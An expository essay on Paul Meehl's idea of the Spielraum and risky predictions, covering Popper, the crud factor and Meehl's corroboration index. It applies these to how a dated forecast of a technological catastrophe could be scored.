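# Meehl's Spielraum and refutable forecasts of technological catastrophe

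## What makes a prediction risky

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, spent much of his career asking when a successful prediction is a reason to believe the theory behind it. He thought a success supports the theory only to the extent that the prediction picked out a small part of what could have happened. He called the whole range of possible outcomes the Spielraum, a German word for room to move. Meehl had psychology in mind, but his question applies to any forecast, including one that artificial intelligence or some other technology will cause a catastrophe. The event that would settle such a forecast may be decades away, so it matters a good deal what else could count against it.

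Meehl worked at the University of Minnesota, and Wikipedia's *Paul E. Meehl* lists him as a founder of the Minnesota Center for the Philosophy of Science, with the philosophers Herbert Feigl and Wilfrid Sellars. Many psychologists know him best for his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) describes the book as early evidence that statistical methods predict behaviour better than clinicians do.

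### The rain example

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, used an invented theory of climate to explain what makes a prediction risky. If he predicts from the theory that it will rain some time next April, and it does, nobody is impressed. If he predicts rain on 7 of the 30 days and exactly seven are wet, a listener might be a little interested but would still suspect luck. The listener would be more impressed if he named the seven days in advance and got them all right. If he also predicts the rainfall for each day, such as 1.7 inches on 4 April and 2.3 inches on 9 April, and the measurements match within a reasonable tolerance, the listener will begin to think that the theory has a lot of merit.

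Meehl attached no probabilities to these predictions, but they are easy to calculate for a place where each April day has a 7-in-30 chance of rain, whatever the weather on the other days. "Some rain in April" excludes only a completely dry month, which would occur there about once in 2,900 years. "Seven wet days" excludes 30 of the 31 possible counts, but seven is the most likely count, and anyone who knew the local climate could guess it and be right about 17% of the time. Naming the days is far harder, because there are 2,035,800 ways to choose 7 days from 30 and the prediction excludes all but one. A blind guesser who already had the right count would still have only about a one in two million chance of getting the days right.

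Predicting how many inches will fall on each wet day makes the forecast riskier still. If a guess at one day's rainfall has a one in ten chance of landing within the tolerance, the chance that seven such guesses all do is one in ten million, multiplied by the chance of naming the right days. Real rain comes in spells, so a guesser who bets on runs of wet days will beat these odds somewhat, but the difference hardly matters. Every prediction in the series came true, and the most impressive are those that the widest range of possible April weather would have proved wrong.

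### Popper on refutation and corroboration

Meehl took the core of this from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled that converts to certain theories of society and the mind saw confirming instances everywhere. "Whatever happened always confirmed it," he wrote. The converts attributed any refusal to accept the theory to class interest or to repressions that still awaited analysis, and so counted the refusal as evidence for the theory.

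In the conclusions that Conversational Leadership's *Science as Falsification* reprints, Popper held that confirmations are easy to find and should count only if they result from risky predictions. A prediction is risky if someone who had never heard of the theory would have expected an outcome incompatible with it. Popper also held that a good theory forbids certain outcomes, that it is better the more it forbids, and that a theory no conceivable event could refute is not scientific.

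If a theory implies that it will rain on 4 April, and the day is dry, then the theory is false. Logicians call this valid inference *modus tollens*. Rain that day wouldn't establish whether the theory is true, because countless other theories also allow it, and it could be expected without any theory. In practice, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions to derive the prediction, such as that the rain gauge works, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false.

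Popper used the word "corroboration" for what a theory gains by surviving tests. Meehl wrote in 1978 that a theory is corroborated to the extent that people have subjected it to dangerous tests, and that the more dangerous the tests it has survived, the better corroborated it is. Corroboration is a record of the tests a theory has survived, not the probability that it is true, and Meehl suspected that every theory, taken literally, is false.

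Meehl hoped a good theory would have verisimilitude, or nearness to the truth. His *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) illustrates the idea with a newspaper report of a car accident. If the reporter gets one driver's middle name wrong and everything else right, nobody would call the report false, though strictly it is. If the street and a driver's whole name are wrong too, the report is further from the truth but still partly true. Verisimilitude depends on the theory and the world, regardless of what anyone knows about either. Corroboration depends on the tests people have run, so an untested theory may be very near the truth and have no corroboration. Meehl admitted that logicians had yet to define verisimilitude adequately, but he didn't think anyone could evaluate theories without some such notion.

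There is a difficulty here. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, gives as Popper's leading idea that evidence never supports a theory inductively; scientists conjecture, test and discard. Yet the listener who starts to trust the weather theory after seven hits looks very much like someone reasoning inductively. Meehl got round this by observing that on this point it makes little difference whether one follows Popper. A Bayesian, who treats belief as a matter of probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, reaches the same verdict by another road. The rule for revising belief in a theory T after an observation O is

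P(T given O) = P(O given T) × P(T) / P(O).

The denominator, P(O), is the probability of the observation before anyone knows whether the theory is true. Meehl called it the "expectedness", a term he took from the philosopher Arthur Pap. The smaller it is, the more a successful prediction raises the probability of the theory.

In the rain example, suppose a listener gives Meehl's theory a 1% chance before April, and the only alternative is luck. A correct prediction of some rain in April leaves the theory at 1%. A correct prediction of seven wet days raises it to about 6%, and correctly naming the seven days raises it above 99.99%. That last figure is too high for real life, where Meehl might have seen a good conventional forecast, but the direction is right. Popper and the Bayesian agree about the observation but disagree about the theory itself. The Bayesian would like the theory to be probable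 from the start, while Popper prized bold theories, which are improbable because they claim so much.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a version of the same demand, which *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) contrasts with Popper's. She thought Popper's measure of severity relied too heavily on theory. She asks researchers to argue from the particular experiment that such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. An advantage of her version is that researchers can often estimate how frequently a wrong hypothesis would pass the test.

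### Why better measurement can make a test easier

Meehl thought psychologists were mostly making predictions like "some rain in April" without realising it. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) presented this problem as a paradox, in which better instruments make it harder for theories to pass their tests in physics but easier in psychology.

In physics, a theory usually implies a number. Suppose that number is 50, on a scale where anything from 0 to 100 was possible. If the instrument is accurate to within 10 units, any reading from 40 to 60 agrees with the theory, so a worthless theory whose number was picked at random would pass the test about one time in five. With an instrument accurate to within 1 unit, it would pass one time in fifty. Its chance of passing approaches zero as the measurement error does.

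A psychological theory usually implies only a direction: one group will score higher than another. Meehl's example was whether girls are brighter than boys. The researcher starts with a "null hypothesis", that there is no difference at all, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the researcher calls the result statistically significant, rejects the null hypothesis and claims support for the theory.

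The null hypothesis is almost always false. Two groups have exactly equal averages only if they match on every cause of the score or their differences cancel out exactly. So some difference exists whether or not the theory has any merit, and a sensitive enough study will find it.

Meehl then imagined two urns, one holding all the theories in some branch of psychology and the other all the experiments anyone could run. Someone blindly draws one slip from each, so the theory has nothing to do with the experiment, and counts the result as a success for the theory if the difference favours whichever group was labelled "experimental". This procedure succeeds half the time with perfect measurement, and less often with poor measurement because the study misses many of the differences that exist. Better instruments and bigger samples therefore raise a worthless theory's chance of success towards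 one half. Meehl compared the result to a theory of weather that "successfully predicted" rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman restates Meehl's point as the claim that physicists try to reject the model they are interested in, while psychologists try to reject a model that nobody believed. Gelman admits that he had read Meehl's paper several times without noticing this point, although Meehl stated it in the opening paragraph.

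### The crud factor

How bad this is depends on the size of the meaningless differences, which Meehl called the crud factor. *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) traces the history of the idea that everything in behavioural research correlates with everything else, at least a little.

Meehl's best illustration uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire with 550 statements. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, looked at the answers of about 25,000 men and 25,000 women whom the Mayo Clinic had tested. The sexes differed significantly on 507 of the statements, although only 60 of the 550 belong to the questionnaire's scale of masculinity and femininity. The 507 included statements about liking poetry, teasing animals, having warm hands and feet, and whether Lincoln was greater than Washington.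 The gaps ranged from a few percentage points to over 30. A theorist who picked a statement at random and predicted that men and women would differ on it would have been right more than nine times in ten.

Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had found much the same in a survey of 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They took 45 variables, such as birth order, religion, liking for school and leisure activities, and tested all 990 pairs. They found that 92% of the pairs were significantly related, and 78% so strongly that chance would produce such a result less than once in a million times. Even boys' preference for particular shop courses was related to which Lutheran synod they belonged to.

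None of these are statistical flukes, a point that *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) repeats from Meehl because people keep getting it wrong. The differences have real causes, but they have no particular connection with the theory being tested.

Meehl estimated how often a theory with no truth in it would pass a test that predicts only the direction of a difference. He assumed that two randomly chosen variables correlate at .30, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. If a researcher divides people into a high and a low half on one variable, the halves will then differ on the other by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). After leafing through journals, he judged 37 people per group to be typical. A study of that size detects such a difference about 64% of the time, and a direction chosen at random is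 right half the time, so the theory passes about one time in three, compared with the nominal rate of one in twenty.

The same calculation works for other group sizes. The last column of the table compares the worthless theory with a good one whose predicted effect is real and one standard deviation in size.

| People per group | Chance that a worthless theory passes | How many times likelier the good theory is to pass |
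|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | about 5 |
| 37 | 32% | about 3 |
| 150 | 50% | about 2 |

A success in a larger study is therefore weaker evidence for the theory. This holds only if the good theory's effect is larger than the crud. If they are the same size, a success multiplies the odds that the theory is true by at most about two, whatever the size of the groups.

The figure of .30 is debatable, and Meehl himself said that nobody had accurate information about it. If it were .10, a worthless theory tested with 37 people per group would pass only about one time in eleven, though a large enough sample would still raise that chance to one half. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* notes that researchers often interpret significant correlations between .1 and .2, which is about the size one would expect from crud. Meehl also excluded pure experiments with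 random assignment from his 1990 argument, a limit Lykken thought too cautious.

One of Gelman's commenters objected that a directional prediction can still be a strong test if the opposite result is a serious possibility. The objection has some merit, because a worthless theory fails a very sensitive directional test half the time and would pass ten independent ones by luck only once in 1,024 trials. But psychologists seldom had such a record. In Meehl's 1978 example of a typical literature review, a theory has seven favourable results and three unfavourable ones, and the reviewer declares it rather well supported. Ten coin tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time. The three failures should also count for more than the seven successes, since only failures permit a valid inference.

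Meehl's remedy was to derive more specific predictions from theories. A theorist who cannot predict a number may still be able to predict a range, the rank order of several quantities, or the shape of a curve, all of which rule out more than a direction alone does. Gelman doubts that psychologists should be pushed towards models like those of physics, because too much is going on in a person's head. He would rather they build the best models they can and keep replacing them. His worry is fair for exact numbers but has less force against ranges, because a theorist can make a range as wide as their uncertainty requires, although a wider range gives the theory less support when it turns out right.

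### Two senses of "risk"

Meehl and Popper called a prediction risky when it was in danger of turning out false, whereas in ordinary speech a risk is a chance that something bad will happen. Meehl's 1978 paper uses both meanings. One of its examples of a theory that faded away is "risky shift", the idea that groups choose more dangerous options than individuals do, which concerns risk in the everyday sense. The reviewer whom Meehl quotes judged the original problem still unsolved after 196 papers in the 1960s.

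In this report, a risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the theory behind it were false, and a hazard claim is a statement about the chance or size of a harm. Forecasts of catastrophe almost unavoidably invite confusion between the two. "Some technology will one day do terrible damage" is a hazard claim, but it is barely risky as a prediction because it would probably come true even if the theory behind it were false. An astronomer who predicts the minute at which an eclipse will begin makes a very risky prediction about something harmless. An engineer who predicts that a particular dam will fail in next spring's flood, when most dams of its kind have stood for decades, makes both a risky prediction and a hazard claim.

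## What the Spielraum is and how its limits are set

The Spielraum is the whole range of outcomes that background knowledge leaves open. The part of that range that a theory allows is the tolerated interval, and an outcome outside it counts against the theory. To say that a prediction is narrow, one first has to decide how wide the Spielraum is. Meehl (1992), in *Cliometric Metatheory*, observed that scientists do this whenever they call a prediction "remarkably precise" or "extremely detailed". Part of what they mean is that the tolerated interval is narrow compared with the Spielraum.

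Nobody can tell how risky a prediction is from the width of its interval alone. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's noon temperature to within two degrees either way has an easy task in Singapore, where noon temperatures vary by only about ten degrees all year. In Minneapolis in April, the range is perhaps three times as wide, so the same four-degree interval is much more likely to miss.

Meehl was a little loose about what belongs in the Spielraum. Within one paragraph he calls it both the range that was "antecedently possible" and the range that was "antecedently conceivable". In *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, a two-part introduction to Meehl's ideas, Nalborczyk describes it as the range of plausible values, which is narrower than either. Meehl's own example fits this description best. He suggested limits of 55 and 145 for a person's IQ. Scores outside those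 limits are possible and conceivable, but rare enough, at about one person in 370, that he left them out.

### The word before Meehl

According to Nalborczyk, Meehl's term "Spielraum" came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Circle took it from Johannes von Kries. Meehl may well have learned it from his teacher Herbert Feigl, a member of the Circle who co-wrote the first paper in English on the group's position.

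Von Kries, a German physiologist who published a book on the principles of probability in 1886, called the set of starting conditions that lead to an outcome its Spielraum. He took the outcome's probability to be the size of that set as a share of all possible starting conditions. In roulette, for example, the colour depends on how fast the croupier spins the wheel and throws the ball, and a tiny change in either speed can switch it. The combinations of speeds that lead to red take up about as much of the whole range as those that lead to black, so the two colours are about equally probable (ignoring the green zero). Von Kries thought this method gave a number only in special cases, such as games of chance, where there is a non-arbitrary way to compare the sizes of the sets.

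Ludwig Wittgenstein applied the word to statements. In proposition 4.463 of his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), he wrote that the conditions under which a proposition is true determine the range it leaves to the facts. "It is raining" leaves the facts much room, since it can be true with or without wind. "It is raining and there is no wind" leaves less. A tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not", leaves open everything that could be the case, which Wittgenstein called logical space, while a contradiction leaves nothing open. In these terms, Popper's complaint about theories that no event could refute is that they leave the facts as much room as a tautology does.

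In a 1930 paper, Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Circle, assigned a size to each proposition's range. A contradiction's range has size zero. When two propositions cannot both be true, the range of "one or the other" is as large as their two ranges added together. The probability of one proposition given another is the size of the range they share divided by the size of the second one's range.

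Rudolf Carnap, also of the Circle, worked this out in detail for simple artificial languages in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He began with complete descriptions of a small world. If the world consists of three coin tosses, there are eight such descriptions, one for each possible sequence of heads and tails. The range of a sentence is the set of descriptions in which it is true, so the range of "the first two tosses are heads" contains two of the eight.

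To get probabilities from this, Carnap had to decide how much weight to give each description. If all eight weigh the same, the probability of a third head after two heads is still one half, and no run of heads, however long, would change it. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of heads. Three heads then gets a quarter of the weight, while the three arrangements with exactly two heads share another quarter and get a twelfth each. After two heads, the only descriptions left are three heads and two heads followed by a tail. The first has three times the weight of the second, so the probability of a third head is three quarters. Both weightings are logically consistent, and someone has to choose between them.

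Meehl used the word differently from all of these writers, for whom a Spielraum is the room that an outcome or a proposition takes up or leaves open. Meehl's Spielraum exists before any theory makes a claim, and he measures what the theory allows against it. Wittgenstein's range of a proposition is therefore closest to Meehl's tolerated interval. Meehl's Spielraum is closer to Wittgenstein's logical space, once we use background knowledge to exclude possibilities not worth taking seriously.

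When the Spielraum in Meehl's sense is large, a theory that allows only a narrow part of it rules out a great deal. Anyone who reads Meehl with the older meaning in mind will take him to mean the opposite, because a theory with a large Spielraum in that sense rules out very little.

### Three ways to set the limits

Nalborczyk finds that Meehl's work, including his 1997 chapter *The Problem Is Epistemology, Not Statistics*, gives three sources for the Spielraum's limits: the definition of the variable, physical facts and background knowledge.

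Definitions give the firmest limits. If a test is marked from 0 to 20, nobody can score 23. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so a theory that predicts only that the correlation is positive allows half of the Spielraum, while one that predicts a correlation between .1 and .3 allows a tenth of it. But limits set by definition can be too wide. If psychologists in some field never expect a correlation stronger than .5 in either direction, the realistic range is half as wide, and the theory that predicts .1 to .3 allows a fifth of it.

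Physical facts can set limits where definitions don't. For human height, Nalborczyk suggests using the heights of the shortest and tallest people alive, very roughly 60 and 250 centimetres. These limits are also wide for most purposes, because nearly all adults fall within a much narrower range.

The last source of limits is background knowledge, which Meehl took to include other accepted theories, earlier research and everyday observation. His limits for IQ, 55 and 145, are an example. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so these limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average. A theory that predicts someone's IQ is between 111 and 114 allows 3 of the 90 points between them, or one thirtieth of the Spielraum. Background knowledge usually gives the most realistic limits, but people can disagree about it, so Meehl proposed that each scientific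 field should settle on conventions for its own subject matter.

Background knowledge also changes. A prediction of the Moon's distance that would once have been astonishing became routine after astronomers worked out the Moon's orbit. It therefore makes sense to judge a prediction against the Spielraum at the time of the prediction. Judging it by later knowledge would make most of the great successes of science look easy.

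### Judging the size of a miss

Meehl used the Spielraum to judge errors as well as intervals. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, he held that what matters is "the size of the error in relationship to the Spielraum", rather than the standard error or the engineer's percentage error. An error of 1,000 miles is enormous in an estimate of the distance between two cities, small for the distance from the Earth to the Moon (about 239,000 miles on average), and negligible for the distance from the Sun to Alpha Centauri (about 25 trillion miles).

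Percentage error would put those three cases in the same order, but Meehl wanted a different measure because percentage error can make even an uninformed guess look good. Suppose someone today predicts how far away the Moon will be on a particular night and is wrong by 1,000 miles. That is only 0.4% of the distance, but the Moon is already known to stay between about 221,000 and 253,000 miles away, so the error is about 3% of the range that was in question. A person who knew only this range and guessed the middle of it could never be wrong by more than 16,000 miles, or about 7% of the average distance.

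Percentage errors also depend on where a scale has its zero. If a forecaster predicts 3 degrees Celsius and the temperature turns out to be 1 degree, the forecast is 200% too high, while a forecast of 22 degrees on a day of 20 degrees is only 10% too high. Both forecasts are wrong by two degrees, so their errors are equal as a share of the same Spielraum, whether the temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

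### When a theory predicts a shape

Some theories are too weak to predict a number but can predict the shape of a curve, for example that learning is fast at first and then levels off. Meehl admitted that the Spielraum is harder to specify for these predictions. Mathematics doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible curves and no obvious way to say what share of them a theory allows. He proposed that researchers survey the published work in a field, such as mammalian learning or human vision, and count how often each shape appears.

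Suppose such a survey found that 80% of published learning curves rise quickly and then level off, and that 5% are S-shaped. A theory that predicts an S-shaped curve takes a much bigger risk than one that predicts the common shape, because researchers rarely see S-shaped curves. Meehl's 1992 wording reverses this. He says that the frequency should be the theory's intolerance, his term for how much a theory rules out, which would give more credit for predicting the common shape. The frequency has to be the share that the theory allows, and the intolerance is the remainder.

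The idea is useful beyond curves. When no definition or physical fact sets the limits, past outcomes in similar cases may set them, if people can agree on which cases are similar.

### Moving the limits

Someone could choose the limits to suit themselves. The same prediction, an IQ between 111 and 114, allows 1.5% of the Spielraum with limits of 0 and 200, 3.3% with Meehl's limits, and 10% with limits of 85 and 115, which contain about two thirds of people. A theory's supporters will be tempted to set the limits far apart, so that the theory seems to rule out more, and its critics will be tempted to set them closer together.

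The choice of limits matters less when the aim is to compare two theories. If one predicts an IQ between 111 and 114 and its rival predicts one between 100 and 120, the rival's interval is nearly seven times as wide whichever limits are chosen, provided they contain both intervals. The limits do affect how impressive each prediction looks on its own.

For a theory judged alone, the best remedy is for supporters and critics to agree on the limits before the result is known, and preferably before anyone has announced an interval. Each side then has a reason to stop the other from cheating. Agreement prevents either side from moving the limits afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the limits are right, because both sides may share mistaken assumptions.

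Meehl also refused to treat an index's imperfection as a decisive objection to it. He thought researchers should test an index by applying it to many theories from the history of science. A convention for setting limits is good if theories that later became established score high under it and theories that scientists later abandoned score low. This test is reasonable for chemistry or genetics, which have plenty of old theories whose fate is known, but it is much less helpful for judging forecasts of an event that has never happened.

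### Linear and logarithmic scales

People who agree on the limits can still disagree about how to measure the space between them. Suppose two forecasters predict how many people a certain kind of accident will kill this century, and both accept limits of 1 and 1,000,000. The first predicts between 10 and 1,000 deaths, and the second between 500,000 and 1,000,000.

On a linear scale, where every death counts the same, the first forecaster allows about 0.1% of the Spielraum and the second allows half of it. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same, the first allows a third and the second about 5%. So which forecaster made the riskier prediction depends on the scale. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit could never reverse a ranking like this, because it stretches every part of the scale equally.

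A logarithmic scale is usually the natural choice for a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as the number of infections early in an epidemic. If there is no good reason to prefer one scale, forecasters can calculate the share on each and claim only what holds on both.

A better solution is to use probabilities instead of lengths. Someone who doesn't hold the theory states how likely they think each outcome is, and the prediction is riskier the less of that probability its interval contains. The chance of between 10 and 1,000 deaths is the same however the axis is scaled. This is Meehl's "expectedness" again, and it also corrects a fault in the simple IQ calculation. The intervals from 111 to 114 and from 141 to 144 each take up one thirtieth of Meehl's Spielraum. But IQ scores follow a bell curve, so about 5.6% of people fall in the first interval and only about 0.15% in the second.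 A stranger is nearly forty times less likely to score in the second interval, so predicting that they will is much riskier.

The drawback is that someone now has to supply a whole set of probabilities instead of only two limits. This is easy for IQ, because psychologists have tested a great many people, but hard for most of the forecasts that matter here. However, measuring lengths on a linear scale also requires an assumption about probability, namely that equal lengths are equally likely.

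### A forecast of 2030 to 2040

Dates illustrate both problems. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone forecasts a particular technological catastrophe between the start of 2030 and the end of 2040, and that everyone agrees it won't happen in 2027. The forecast allows 11 years, but it isn't clear how many years those 11 should be counted out of.

If the Spielraum runs from 2028 to the end of 2100, it contains 73 years and the forecast allows 11 of them, or 15%. Extending it to the end of 2500 gives 473 years and lowers the share to 2.3%, so the forecaster could appear more than six times as daring just by choosing a later end date. A critic could instead shorten the Spielraum by arguing that the catastrophe will happen by 2045 or not at all, which leaves 18 years and raises the share to 61%.

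The results differ again on a logarithmic scale. The forecast covers the period from 3 to 14 years after the end of 2026, and the Spielraum begins 1 year after that date.

| End of the Spielraum | Share allowed, linear scale | Share allowed, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 15% | 36% |
| 2500 | 2.3% | 25% |

On the logarithmic scale, the choice of horizon matters much less, because the four centuries after 2100 add less to the Spielraum than the years from 2028 to 2100 do. But this scale is sensitive to where the Spielraum begins. If it began one month ahead instead of one year, the shares would fall to 23% and 18%.

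None of these calculations allows for the possibility that the catastrophe will never happen, which may be what most critics of the forecast expect. "Never" isn't a date, so it has no length on either scale. Anyone who calculates the forecast's share of a Spielraum that ends in 2100 is assuming that the catastrophe will happen by then.

### Events without precedent

The three sources of limits are of little help for something that has never happened. Definitions limit the size of a disaster to between 0% and 100% of people killed, but they don't set a latest date. Physical facts do set one, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. With a limit that distant, even a forecast that allowed any date in the next ten thousand years would seem extraordinarily precise.

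The two sides disagree about which background knowledge is relevant, so they can't settle the limits of the Spielraum by consulting what they both know. A critic may point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity and conclude that the chance of it happening this century is tiny. Someone who expects a catastrophe may answer that the technology in question is unlike any earlier one, so we can learn little from the record.

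They can still make some progress if the critic gives a probability for each year. Suppose the critic thinks that from 2028 on, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year if it has not happened already. The chance that it happens between 2030 and 2040 is then about 1.1%. A critic who put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 would get about 10%. Neither has to choose a final year or a scale, because the remaining probability includes the possibility that the catastrophe never happens.

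The critic supplies the figure because its purpose is to show how surprising the forecast would be to someone who rejects the theory behind it. The figure can do this even if it is wrong or poorly supported. Having the critic supply it also discourages exaggeration. A critic who puts the yearly chance of the catastrophe at one in a million makes the forecast look absurd today, but would have to give the theory far more credit if the catastrophe came on time.

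## Meehl's index of how well a prediction did

Meehl's corroboration index is the product of two scores, one for the width of the tolerated interval and one for the size of the miss, each measured relative to the Spielraum. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* gives the formulas, in which S is the width of the Spielraum, I is the width of the tolerated interval, and D is the distance from the outcome to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the outcome falls inside it.

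closeness = 1 − D/S

intolerance = 1 − I/S

index = closeness × intolerance

Closeness is 1 for any hit and falls as the miss grows. Intolerance approaches 1 as the interval shrinks to a single value. Because Meehl multiplied them, a high score requires both. A claim that tolerates every outcome can't be wrong, but its intolerance is 0 and so is its index. Only an exact value that turns out to be right scores 1. (Nalborczyk's article states at one point that an intolerance of 1 and a closeness of 0 give an index of 1. By the formula they give 0, and he evidently meant a closeness of 1.)

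*Appraising and Amending Theories* illustrates the idea with two theories about a correlation. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so S is 2. One theory predicts only that the correlation will be above 0, and the other predicts that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3. The observed correlation is 0.4.

| Prediction | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
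| Anything from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theory that was wrong gets a much higher score than the theory that was right.

### Why Meehl wanted the near miss to win

On a strict reading of Popper, the observation refutes "between 0.1 and 0.3" and corroborates "above 0". Meehl kept Popper's emphasis on risk but asked "How close did I come?" instead of whether the theory passed its test.

Meehl wanted to measure how close a prediction came to being right, for two reasons. He thought that nearly all theories are false if taken literally, so a strict test with good enough instruments would eventually fail nearly all of them without showing which were near the truth. He also thought that a theory that is nearly right should produce predictions that are nearly right.

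The other reason comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon's principle, as Meehl used it, that a theory earns credit by predicting facts that would be improbable if the theory were false. Meehl called such a success a "damn strange coincidence", and a near miss can be one too. Suppose one naturalist predicts that a flock of geese will return on 12 April, and another predicts a return in the first half of the year. If the geese arrive on 13 April, only the second naturalist was right, but most people would trust the first one more to predict next year's return.

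This credit matters when a prediction fails and scientists have to decide whether to repair the theory. Meehl thought a theory was worth repairing if it had "money in the bank", which it could earn through near misses as well as hits.

Meehl's argument for rewarding near misses is good, but his index scores large misses too highly. The theory that predicts "above 0" can score at most 0.5, even when it is right. The theory that predicts 0.1 to 0.3 would score more than that for any observed correlation higher than about −0.79. At −0.5, it would have the wrong sign and a large error but still score 0.63. Narrower limits on the possible correlations help somewhat. If psychologists agreed that no correlation in their field lies outside −0.5 to 0.5, the same miss would score 0.32.

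### Fixing in advance what is good enough

Five years before Meehl published the index, Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, proposed a simpler way to deal with near misses. Their "good-enough principle" requires researchers to decide before an experiment how large a discrepancy they will overlook. A physicist whose theory implies the value 2 should predict 2 plus or minus some margin, because no theory is exactly true and a perfect instrument would always find some discrepancy. A psychologist who tests the null hypothesis of no difference should likewise test whether the difference is within some margin of zero. The null hypothesis can then be true, and a large enough sample no longer guarantees that the researcher will reject it.

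Under the principle, a theorist who makes a directional prediction must say how much higher one group will score than the other. Serlin and Lapsley considered Meehl's worry that a theory with no merit, whose predicted directions are in effect random, would still be right half the time. They replied that the case is imaginary because real theorists deduce the direction of a difference from their theories. This reply misses the purpose of Meehl's example. He uses the worthless theory for comparison, like the placebo in a drug trial, and a good theory hardly does better.

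They also replied, correctly, that a margin makes the test harder to pass even for a theory that picks directions at random. Suppose the true differences in some field follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale psychologists usually use for such differences. With perfect measurement, a worthless theory that predicts only a direction passes half the time. If it has to predict a difference of more than 0.1, it passes 42% of the time. With a margin of 0.5 it passes 16% of the time, and with a margin of 1 about 2%.

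So the principle is of little use unless the margin is large compared with the meaningless differences that Meehl called crud. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) argued that for a theory to do better than chance, it must do better than the crud in its field. He leaned towards thinking that large surveys to estimate the crud would be worthwhile, but he wasn't sure.

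Nalborczyk points out that Meehl's index is one way to quantify the good-enough principle. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide how large a miss is tolerable. But the theorist still has to announce the interval beforehand. Otherwise anyone who had seen a correlation of 0.4 could "predict" exactly 0.4 and score 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether the timing matters in itself. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that we have no general reason to prefer a predicted result to one that was already known. On this view, it matters whether the result follows from the theory or the theorist has to add it by hand. Two of Syrjänen's "predictive virtues", veridicality and specificity, closely resemble closeness and intolerance in Meehl's index. Someone who just copies down 0.4 deserves no credit on either view. Announcing the interval early is useful mainly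 because outsiders often can't tell whether a number followed from a theory.

### Track records and curve shapes

Meehl judged a theory on several experiments by averaging its scores and reporting the average with the number of experiments. A record of (1, 10) means the theory made ten exact predictions, all correct. He also suggested reporting the standard deviation of the scores, which distinguishes a theory that scores 0.75 every time from one that alternates between 0.5 and 1.

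Averages work badly for directional predictions. Meehl wrote in his 1990 article on research summaries that a record of seven successes and three failures was "about as close to worthless as one can get" for judging how near a theory is to the truth. Serlin and Lapsley had disagreed with an earlier version of this complaint, pointing out that successful theories in physics had survived many contrary results and that scientists are right to keep a theory until a better one comes along.

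The index can't settle this dispute, because the failures barely lower the score. If a theory predicts ten positive correlations and all ten are positive, its average score is 0.5. If three of them are −0.1 instead, each of those scores 0.475 and the average drops only to 0.4925. A theory that got all ten signs wrong would still average 0.475 if every correlation were −0.1.

Meehl also showed how to rescale the index so that a weak theory scores 0 and a strong one scores 1. If "weak" means a correct directional prediction and "strong" means a correct exact value, the simplest formula that does this is

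rescaled index = 2 × index − 1.

The near miss in the correlation example then scores 0.71, and the correct directional prediction scores 0. This looks more sensible, because it gives no credit for the kind of success that Meehl thought nearly worthless. Any prediction that scored below 0.5 before now has a negative score.

He extended the index to theories that predict the shape of a curve, replacing I/S with the share of published curves that have that shape. If 5% of learning curves are S-shaped, a theory that predicts an S-shaped curve has an intolerance of 0.95. Closeness then has to measure how well the data fit the predicted shape. One could draw the S-shaped curve that best fits the data and take the average gap between the curve and the data as a share of the vertical range. With an average gap of 8%, the theory would score 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.87.

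That score would mean little unless the theory also limited where the curve bends. The upper half of an S-shaped curve rises quickly and then levels off, like an ordinary learning curve. If the theorist may put the lower bend before the first observation, an S-shaped curve will fit ordinary learning data very well, and the theory will score about 0.95 whichever shape is true.

### What a blind guess scores

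A measure of how well a prediction did should give a low score to a forecaster who knows only the limits of the Spielraum, but Meehl's index can give a high one. Suppose this forecaster always predicts the midpoint. The prediction has an intolerance of 1 because it allows only a single value. The outcome can't be further away than half the Spielraum, so closeness never falls below 0.5 and neither does the index. If all outcomes are equally likely, the average miss is a quarter of the Spielraum and the average score is 0.75. Even a forecaster who picks a value at random averages 0.67. Someone who correctly predicts which half of the Spielraum the outcome will fall in scores lower, always getting 0.5.

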